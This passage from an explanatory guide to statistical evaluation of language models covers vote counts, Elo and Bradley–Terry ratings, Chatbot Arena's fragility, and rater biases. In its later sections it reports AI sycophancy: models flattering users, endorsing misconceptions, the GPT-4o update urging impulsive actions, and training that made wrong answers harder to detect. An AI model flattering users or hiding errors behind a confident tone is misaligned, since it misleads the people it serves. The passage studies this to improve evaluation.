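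Wei and colleagues analysed 4,004 comparisons between translation systems from Microsoft's internal testing. Each comparison used about 1,200 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. For most of the ten most-compared language pairs, fewer than half of the results were significant. For English to German, the tests could reliably detect a difference of 3.5 points, but the median difference between systems was 0.7 points. The researchers estimated that detecting a one-point difference could take at least twice as many scores, and concluded that some differences will have to remain unknown.

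Summaries pose the same difficulty. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), annotators checked which facts from a reference summary appeared in each system's summary. This task is more objective than choosing a favourite, and agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75). But when two systems were close on an automatic measure of overlap with the reference, the power to detect a difference between them was only about 20% with 100 documents and 50% with 500. Recent studies had typically used 50 to 100 documents. As the variance formula would predict, high agreement did not make up for having too few documents.

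*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* suggests planning a study by collecting a pilot sample of 30 to 100 votes and putting its win rate into the formula. In the paper's example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, so the full study needs about 730 votes for 90% power. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, the study would need only 66 votes, and if it were 50%, no number would be enough. A pilot this small can show that a difference is huge, but it estimates the size of a modest one poorly. It is safer to choose the smallest win rate that would matter, such as 55%, and collect enough votes to detect it.

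Researchers can also save money by stopping early, if they plan for it. Testing after every batch and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives, because each test is another opportunity for one. Wei and colleagues simulated a plan with three tests, each using a stricter threshold of 0.0221, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. They also stopped a comparison when p was above 0.5, since it was unlikely to become significant. For the same average power, the plan reduced the scores needed per comparison from 1,200 to 990.

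### When the majority decides

Studies with three votes per prompt often report only the majority verdict, as Chen and colleagues did for their interactive web pages. Majority verdicts estimate the share of prompts on which a panel of three would choose A, while individual votes estimate the chance that a random person prefers A on a random prompt.

Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer A. Counting each vote separately gives a win rate of 60%. A panel of three chooses A when all three members prefer it (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so the win rate by majorities is 64.8%. It rises to 68% with panels of five and 98% with panels of 101, even though neither the models nor the raters' tastes have changed.

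The majority figure is higher but is weaker evidence. With 100 prompts and three votes on each, the 60% from individual votes is about 3.5 standard errors above an even split in this example. The 64.8% from majorities is only about 3.0 above it, because taking the majority discards the difference between 2–1 and 3–0 votes.

For the same reason, a reader cannot work out the vote share from the majority result. A model that wins 70% of verdicts from panels of three may have received as few as 47% of the votes, if all its wins were 2–1 and all its losses 3–0, or as many as 80%, if its wins were 3–0 and its losses 2–1.

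With large panels, counting individual votes and counting each panel's majority verdict can favour different models. Suppose 70% of the prompts are everyday cooking questions, on which 55% of people prefer model A, and the rest are about food allergies, on which only 10% do. A would get 41.5% of the votes but 70% of the verdicts, because a very large panel would choose A on every everyday question.

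Majority voting, like discarding votes, makes sense when raters disagree because some made mistakes, but not when their tastes differ. For a claim about what users prefer, the share of individual votes is easier to interpret, and researchers can compare it across studies with different numbers of raters.

### Why some researchers recommend more than ten raters

Two papers by overlapping teams seem to contradict the advice to collect one vote per prompt. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *Forest vs Tree* that the smallest sufficient budget almost always used more than ten responses per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) report in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures, and that as many as 100 may be better.

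Both papers study a different kind of test, in which people label items, for example by saying whether a social media comment is toxic. Researchers then score two models by how closely they match the human labels, without anyone comparing the models' answers directly.

Pandita and colleagues used simulations based on datasets of human labels, including toxicity labels for 107,620 comments. For each simulated comment, the program sets the share of people who would call it toxic. It uses that share to draw K human labels and K labels from model A, and a distorted share to draw K labels from model B. This makes model A better by design, and the researchers looked for the smallest number of labels needed to detect that difference.

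The number of responses needed, and the best way to divide them among comments, depended on how the models were scored. In the toxicity simulation, comparing each model's full spread of labels with the human spread required 1,000 responses, with 120 for each of about eight comments. Comparing majority labels required 2,500 responses, and one response per comment worked best.

To score a model on the spread of opinion, researchers have to know the spread for each comment. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic, and a model predicts 60%. If only one person labels the comment, the observed share is either 0% or 100%, so the perfect prediction looks wrong by 60 or 40 points. These errors don't cancel over many comments, because each is measured as a distance, which is never negative, and they can hide a real difference between two models. With 100 raters, the observed share would usually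 be within about 5 points of the truth.

A win rate can be accurate even if the results for individual prompts are not. If 60% of people prefer A on a prompt but the only rater chooses B, that vote lowers A's win rate. Votes on other prompts will raise it by chance, so these errors average out as the number of prompts grows.

Homan and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On a measure of average error, their simulations needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance with 1,000 items. Their Wins measure, the closest of their measures to a win rate, counts how often model A's error is smaller than model B's. It worked better with more items and fewer responses per item. Extra responses help less with Wins because the gap between two errors may change from sample to sample without changing which is smaller.

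Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items for matching the majority label and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. They compare the choice to judging a restaurant. Having a thousand people each try one meal gives a better overall impression, while having twenty people all try the same fifty meals gives more information about particular dishes.

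These papers give little guidance on how many distinct people a preference study should recruit. Homan and colleagues deliberately ignored which rater gave which response, so their simulations leave out lasting differences between raters. They suggest that their method could be adapted to ratings of generated text by simulating the ratings each model's answers receive, but they did not do this in their experiments. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommended plans on newly collected labels because it would have cost too much.

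Some questions about preferences do need many votes per prompt. A company cannot tell from one vote per prompt whether users are divided over long recipes, or which questions A answers worse than B. It can collect some repeated votes without losing much precision. With 3,000 votes, it could show 2,400 prompts to one rater each and another 200 to three raters each. By the earlier figures, the standard error would rise only from 0.9 to about 1.0 points, and the company could use the 200 repeated prompts to estimate how often raters agree.

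## Ranking several models from pairwise votes

Researchers often compare more than two models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the 24 snapshots in Anthropic's Constitutional AI tests made 276. A table of 276 win rates is hard to read, and some pairs will have few votes or none. Researchers therefore usually give each model one rating and calculate the expected win rate between two models from the difference in their ratings.

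### From win rates to ratings

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced in 1952. It uses the same formula as the reward models described earlier, but it scores a whole language model instead of a single answer. Researchers often report the scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, A's expected win rate is

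1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

To turn a win rate p into a rating difference, they use

d = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

Lee and colleagues' RLAIF model beat the supervised baseline 71% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 156 points.

| Rating difference | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 22 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 156 | 71% |
| 400 | 91% |

As with reward-model scores, only the differences between ratings matter, so researchers fix one model's rating at a convenient number and rate the others relative to it. A rating of 1,200 in one study therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1,200 in another.

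Ratings can also predict the result between two models that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, the formula multiplies the two odds and predicts that A will beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

Lee and colleagues' results can be used to check this kind of prediction. Their RLHF model beat the baseline 73% of the time, a lead of 173 points, 17 more than the RLAIF model's. The formula therefore predicts that the RLAIF model would win about 48% of comparisons with the RLHF model. In the direct comparison it won 50%, a difference well within the margin of error.

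### All the votes at once, or one at a time

To fit Bradley–Terry ratings, a program starts with any set of ratings and calculates the probability of each vote that raters cast. It then adjusts the ratings until the combined probability of those votes is as high as possible. The order of the votes doesn't affect the ratings.

The original Elo system updates the ratings after every vote instead. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the rule as

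new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected win rate)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. Suppose two models start at 1,400, K is 32, and each wins one vote. If A wins first, it rises to 1,416 and B falls to 1,384. A's expected win rate is now 55%, so when B wins the second vote, A loses about 17.5 points, more than it had gained. B finishes 3 points ahead. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead.

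Giving more weight to recent results makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but not for a language model that doesn't change. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 votes between two models and calculated Elo ratings from the same votes in different orders. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time, but when its win rate was close to 50%, a single order could rank the worse model first. Averaging over at least 100 random orders made the ratings much steadier.

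Reshuffling the votes removes only the effect of their order. A model with a true win rate of 51% will lose the majority in about a quarter of samples of 1,000 votes, and every reshuffling of such a sample will contain the same misleading majority.

The choice of K can also change the ranking. In one simulation by Boubdir and colleagues, model B had a 51% chance of beating model C. Even after averaging over 100 match orders, B finished 19 points below C when K was 1 and 8 points above it when K was 16. The researchers suggest that ratings moved too slowly with the smaller K to reach the right ranking.

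Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that ratings updated vote by vote never converge to the true values, while ratings fitted to all the votes at once do, provided true values exist. There is little reason to update ratings one vote at a time when the models do not change. Many researchers still call the fitted ratings "Elo scores", so readers need to check which method produced a reported score.

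### What a single rating assumes

True values exist only if one scale of quality can account for all the votes. Suppose the kitchen company adds a third model, C, which suggests cheap ingredients. A third of its raters are bakers, a third are busy parents and a third are students, and they rank the models as follows:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakers | A | B | C |
| Parents | B | C | A |
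| Students | C | A | B |

Bakers and students prefer A to B, so A wins that comparison 67% of the time. Bakers and parents prefer B to C, and parents and students prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A, also 67% of the time. The results form a cycle even though each rater's preferences are consistent.

No set of ratings can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If each pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair. If some pairs have more votes than others, the ranking depends on which pairs the company tested most.

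The method also assumes that a model's strength is the same for every prompt and every rater. This assumption can fail even when the votes contain no cycle. Suppose half the kitchen questions are so easy that raters choose either answer equally often. On the hard half, A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Overall, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, so the formula predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time. But even if A beats C on 99% of the hard questions, it wins only half of the easy ones, so it wins about 74% overall. Ratings based on comparisons between close neighbours would exaggerate the gap between A and C.

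The problem gets worse if raters compare different pairs of models on different prompts. If they compare A with B on bread and B with C on food allergies, a prediction for A against C combines two largely unrelated tests. It is safer to use the same mix of prompts and raters for every pair. Researchers can then compare each predicted win rate with the observed one, and a large mismatch suggests that one rating per model is not enough.

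### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic used Elo scores to compare models in its first Constitutional AI paper. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used them again in *Collective Constitutional AI*, which tested two constitutions, the lists of principles that guide the AI labeller. They asked 1,002 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow, and the participants proposed statements and cast 38,252 votes on them.

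The researchers turned the statements with the broadest support into a "Public" constitution. They trained one model with it and another with Anthropic's "Standard" constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the human labels for helpfulness and the random seeds.

Raters from Surge AI then talked to two models at once and chose one of the two replies at each turn. The researchers collected 500 comparisons for each pair among the Public model, the Standard model and Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic product that they used as a reference. They fixed Claude Instant's rating at 0 and reported these scores:

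| | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Raters most likely found the Standard model slightly more harmless than the Public model, with an expected win rate of 53%, but the paper's wording is inconsistent. The second row of its table is labeled "Harmfulness", which would make the Standard model the more harmful one. The text calls the same scores "harmlessness", but then says people found the Standard model slightly more "helpful". Both "Harmfulness" and "helpful" are probably slips.

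The paper describes this 22-point gap as "only just statistically significant", but neither obvious reading of the table's ± figures supports that. If they are 95% margins of error, the margin for the difference between the two models is about 12.6 points (√(8.9² + 8.9²)), and a 22-point gap is highly significant (p < 0.001). If they are standard errors, the gap is only 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.08), which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

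They appear to be standard errors, given the number of votes. The two models had 500 comparisons with each other, and their results against Claude Instant add about as much information as another 250. With 750 independent votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 1.8 percentage points, or 12.7 rating points, almost exactly what the table implies. If they are standard errors, the 95% interval for the Standard model's win rate on harmlessness runs from just under 50% to 57%. The true interval is probably wider, because several votes came from the same conversation.

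In their abstract, Huang, Liao and colleagues call the two models equivalent in helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness result supports this reasonably well, since the 90% interval for the Standard model's win rate runs from about 47% to 53%. For harmlessness, the interval runs from about 50% to 56%, so the study does not establish that the win rate is within 5 percentage points of 50%. Raters may have found the Standard model noticeably more harmless, or no more harmless than the other model.

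Both models learned from AI feedback, so comparing them tests the labeller's instructions, not the value of AI feedback itself. Instructions can make a larger difference than they did here. When Lee and colleagues gave their labeller more detailed instructions, the resulting model won 59% of comparisons against the model whose labeller had brief instructions, a lead of about 63 Elo points.

### Public voting sites

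Chatbot Arena uses the same kind of rating on a far larger scale. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site reveals the models' names only after a visitor has voted. Visitors also write the prompts, so the site constantly gets new ones, and it has far more raters than a laboratory could hire. But the researchers have little control over who votes or what they ask. The models also differ in size, data and training, so a high rank is not evidence that AI feedback helped.

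Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how easily deleting votes could change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. In a dataset of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes changed the top model.

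Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first and second. In both deleted votes, one of these versions lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about packaging Python code and once on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. The more surprising a result is, the more it changes the ratings. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a loss lowers its rating almost twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent.

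MT-Bench's ranking was much less sensitive to deleted votes. Experts, mostly graduate students, had compared models' answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Huang, Shen and colleagues had to delete 92 of the 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to move Anthropic's Claude-v1 above GPT-4. They suggest that expert raters and better questions may explain the difference. But MT-Bench covered only six models, and its top two may have been further apart than Chatbot Arena's, which were both versions of GPT-4. When the researchers removed every vote involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, they then had to delete 38 votes instead of two to change the leader.

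Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games also changed the top-ranked team, so a ranking can be sensitive to a few results even when nobody doubts who won each game.

### What a few deleted votes can show

If A wins 5,001 votes and B wins 4,999, deleting three of A's votes puts B first. The 95% interval for A's win rate runs from about 49% to 51%, so even the full set of votes is not good evidence that A is better. When a handful of votes can change the leader, the top models are best treated as nearly tied.

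Huang, Shen and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would affect the ranking most, so their result does not mean that losing a few votes by accident would change it. When they deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575) at random, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On MT-Bench, the top model stayed first in all 100.

A small lead isn't necessarily due to chance just because deleting a small share of the votes would erase it. If A has a win rate of w against B, the two models become level when a share 2w − 1 of all votes is deleted, all of them votes for A. At 51%, that share is 2%, whether there are 100 votes or a million. But 51% of a million independent votes would be overwhelming evidence of a small but real preference. The number of votes affects statistical significance but has little effect on this kind of sensitivity, which depends mostly on the size of the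 lead.

A large lead is much less sensitive to the removal of votes. Bringing the RLAIF model level with Lee and colleagues' baseline would require deleting 42% of the votes, all of them in favour of RLAIF.

Rankings that allow for uncertainty are harder to change. Chatbot Arena has also used a method that ranks one model below another only if their 95% intervals do not overlap, so several models can share first place. Huang, Shen and colleagues had to delete 29 votes to change which models shared first place under this method. They therefore argue that ignoring the margin of error does not cause the fragility. But any method with a cutoff has borderline cases, where a tiny shift makes two intervals overlap or separate.

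### Submitting many versions and publishing one

A company can also influence its rank by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels without publishing every score. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. The paper acknowledges that several of them work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

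The best score among several versions will usually be too high, even if the versions are identical, because chance raises some scores and lowers others. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. With that error, the best score among two identical versions would be about 4 points too high on average, among 27 about 13 points, and among 50 about 14.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The site's operator, now called Arena, replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its best score takes advantage of that noise.

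The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the gain depended on how much the simulated versions varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

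Arena's figure is close to the 14 points expected from chance alone. A 14-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 52%, but gaining 14 points could move a model up several places where ratings are close together.

If the versions really differ, the highest-scoring one may also be the best, and Arena argues that helping developers find it is useful. But users benefit only if the company releases that version. In an April 2025 statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They promised to add the publicly available version too.

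Companies also receive prompts and votes from the site, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this material in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge, so the experiment does not show how much human voters would prefer the trained model. But the result gives some reason to doubt that a gain on the site would be equally large on other prompts.

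### How the site works now

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three per company at a time. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. If a company later releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes.

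New votes help because the luck that made one version look best in private testing will not carry over to them. But if Arena pools old and new votes, some of the advantage remains. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena said it planned to require 2,000 new votes when a company tested more than ten versions. Adding those to 3,000 old votes would reduce an excess of 14 points only to about 8. Calculating the final score from new votes alone would remove the excess.

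The site now fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. The company, then called LMArena, released the code, which adjusts for some models appearing in more comparisons than others. The code can also control for the style of the answers.

Arena has extended the formula to correct other biases. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. In these votes, people tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias so that the program can estimate how much position or a shared company affects the votes and separate that from the model's rating, though this works only for biases that someone has noticed and measured.

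Arena's leaderboard also shows a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose three models score 1,500, 1,495 and 1,470, each with a margin of 10 points either way. The first two could each be first or second, while the third can only be third. The order of the scores alone doesn't show that the first two are practically tied.

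Since July 2026, Arena has also offered automatic rankings. According to its *Product Changelog*, these come from reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. The reward models can rank a new model before people vote on it, but, like other machine judges, they are not an independent test of a model trained on similar judgements.

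## When the preferred answer is not the better answer

In the kitchen example, model A's answer allows cooked rice to stay in the fridge for two weeks. Suppose 70% of all possible raters would choose it because they don't know the safe limit. With 10,000 votes, the company could estimate that share to within about 1 percentage point, but it could not tell from the votes that the advice is dangerous.

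Random mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, vary from rater to rater and largely cancel out, but mistakes that most raters share do not. If the company wants the win rate that fully informed raters would produce, then

average squared error = shared bias² + variance of one vote / number of votes

The shared bias is the difference between the win rate from informed raters and the win rate the company would get from an unlimited number of its actual raters. If the bias is 10 points, the typical error is about 11 points with 100 votes and still about 10 with 2,500. Majority verdicts can make the bias worse because they exaggerate whatever most raters prefer, even when it is the wrong answer.

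Unnoticed errors can easily produce a bias of that size. Suppose model A makes a factual error in 20% of its answers and model B makes none. Raters who notice no error choose A 65% of the time, and raters who notice one always choose B. If they noticed every error, A would win 52% of comparisons. If they noticed only one in five, A would win about 62%.

### Confident tone

How often raters notice errors depends partly on how an answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction either told the models to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", told them to be cautious and uncertain, or gave no direction about tone. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share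 of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers seem to have checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so the difference between their 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for assertive answers is far too large to be chance. Long words did not have the same effect as a confident tone. The crowdworkers marked similar shares of simply worded and complex answers as wrong, 5.1% and 4.4%, while the researchers marked 25.0% and 18.6%.

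Inattention explains little of the gap. In another experiment in the paper, some answers had been written for a different prompt, and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. But they also rated these answers as less factual, even though being paired with the wrong prompt doesn't make an answer less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of specific faults.

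Factual errors affected overall quality scores much less than refusals did. Assertiveness and quality scores correlated at 0.68, although this doesn't show whether confidence raised the scores or good answers just sounded more confident.

The answers came from 2023 models, so the error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The raters' preference for a confident tone will probably last longer, and it matters for AI feedback because an AI labeller may share it. Training would then make the model sound more confident, and human raters would prefer its answers without noticing the errors hidden by the tone.

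### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for instance by flattering users or endorsing their mistakes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its causes in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected which answer people preferred.

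No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, though truthfulness also helped. A 6-point effect is larger than most of the differences that studies have found between AI and human labels.

In a second experiment, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and an answer that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for misconceptions that an AI model rated as more likely to be true.

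This probably understates the problem in one way, because the crowdworkers were judging someone else's conversation and had no belief of their own at stake. But it may also overstate the problem, because the hardest group includes debatable claims, such as "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", and the researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. A rater who sided with the user on those claims was not necessarily fooled.

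Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the false answer above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues also told a model to write deceptive answers, sampled 4,096 for each prompt, and used the reward model to pick the best. For about three quarters of the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer still supported the false belief. A perfect judge of truth would have reduced that to about a quarter, because some of the 4,096 answers were truthful despite the instruction.

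Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that after a model was trained on human feedback, raters approved of its answers more often, even though the answers were not correct more often. Approval rose partly because the model's wrong answers became harder for people to recognise.

More recent experiments have put participants in the position of the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than responses from a less agreeable model, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions. Both results held whether participants read a hypothetical conversation or chatted live.

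In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then each chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but not detectably more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Asking them only which AI was "better" would not have shown this difference.

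Agreeing with a user is often correct, so a test can't count all agreement as a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test called SycoDrift, which labels each of the user's claims by its validity, the stakes and how open the question is. The grader can then penalise agreement only where the claim needed correcting.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

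OpenAI had tested the update automatically, asked expert testers to talk to it and tried it on a small number of users. In such trials, the company looks at side-by-side preferences, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and how much people use the model. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

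OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The company published no win rate, so it is unclear how strongly users preferred the update or how much the side-by-side comparisons influenced the decision.

The user trial was also not fully independent of the training. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings, on which the model would probably do well whether or not it had become more useful. In its first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over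 time.

A known risk needs its own test, and OpenAI said it would add one for sycophancy. It is less clear that OpenAI should have trusted its expert testers over its users, because the company doesn't report how often testers think a model feels slightly off when nothing is wrong. If they say this about most updates, their unease was weak evidence at the time.

### Expert judges

The most obvious way to catch errors that other raters miss is to recruit raters who know the subject. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work, uses such raters. It compares models with human professionals instead of with a supervised baseline, so it does not measure the effect of AI feedback, but it shows what careful expert comparison involves.

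The researchers collected tasks from people in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, such as spreadsheets or slide decks. The experts ranked the finished work and explained their choices. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The source was not always hidden, because work by the model Grok occasionally included the model's own name.

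Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the main results, with experts judging its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Two experts who judged the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a win against a tie as half an agreement. Choosing a win, tie or loss at random, with equal probability, would give about 56% on this measure. Even with an hour per comparison, these experts agreed no more often than the raters of summaries and research reports in other studies. They agreed most on the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

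Experts also rewarded presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its files thoroughly, especially their formatting, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A client would care about the layout of a slide deck too, so the experts were not wrong to reward it, but their overall preference is not a measure of accuracy.

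A win rate also treats every loss as equally bad. To find out how serious GPT-5's failures were, the researchers asked other experts to rate work that had lost to a professional's. In about 23% of these ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work to be better. Their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker. In around 29% of the ratings, they called it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% in which they called it catastrophic, a category that covered mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. The follow-up covered only work that had lost, so if an expert had missed a dangerous error and preferred GPT-5's work, nobody would have checked it again.

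In the MultiPref data that Jha analysed, experts' and crowdworkers' labels ranked the models in the same order, but three LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts'. If AI labellers also agree more with crowdworkers, then crowdworkers are slightly more likely than experts to share the preferences a model learned in training. That would make them a weaker check on AI feedback, even if they are adequate for ranking ordinary models.

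How well the expert knows the question also matters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) assigned research reports to raters at random, to experts in the field, and to the people who had asked the questions. The last group knew what a complete answer required, so they should rely less on surface features. But the random group gave an overall preference while the other two judged separate qualities, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

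Expert comparisons take so much time that it is tempting to replace the experts. GDPval's main results used nine comparisons per task for each of the seven models, or 1,980 per model. At an hour each, testing one model takes about 2,000 hours of professional time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an LLM judge for GDPval tasks instead, and reports that three possible judges gave the same verdict 72.3–77.2% of the time. This suggests the judges are consistent with one another, but they could agree because they make the same mistakes. GDPval's own automatic grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. It agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models often favour their own answers.

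### Time, sources and separate checks

Raters without special knowledge could still catch many errors by looking things up, but telling them to do so is not enough. Hosking and colleagues asked the crowdworkers who marked errors to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. They paid £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay in their experiments was over £13 an hour, so at that rate a pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a crowdworker had to read the prompt and two answers and check each answer for seven kinds of error, which probably left most of them little time to search.

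Paying for more time would help, but not every rater needs to check every answer. The kitchen company could keep its ordinary raters to judge preference and hire a food-safety specialist to read 200 answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. It might then report that people prefer A 65% of the time, and that 6% of A's answers and 2% of B's contain dangerous advice. Readers could then decide how to weigh the two results. They can't do this with a single win rate, which also gives little weight to errors that raters rarely notice.

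A check like this needs a large sample if the errors are rare. Even if the specialist found no dangerous advice in 200 randomly chosen answers, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. For a popular cooking assistant, that might mean thousands of dangerous answers a day. The company could improve the check by adding questions about risky subjects, such as leftovers, home canning and allergies, and reporting those results separately.

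It is better to have different people judge preference and correctness, since a rater's general impression can affect both. Hosking and colleagues also found that overall scores followed errors more closely when raters checked for errors first than when they gave only an overall score. Researchers could have raters check for errors first to get better-informed votes, but those votes would no longer describe what ordinary readers prefer, and they would still miss any errors the raters failed to find.

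Researchers can also measure what people achieve with an answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) uses four versions of an assistant, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. In one task, participants receive feedback on their writing and revise it, and the researchers examine the revisions and the quality of the final text. This could show that people enjoy flattering feedback but write no better after receiving it, whereas a vote on the feedback would show only which feedback they prefer.

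### AI assistance for raters

An AI assistant can find sources and point out possible errors faster than a person can, but raters may simply accept its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of assistance for people checking whether sentences were factually correct, focusing on cases where the assistant was not very confident. When raters saw its verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its confidence level, they tended to rely on it too much and repeat its mistakes.

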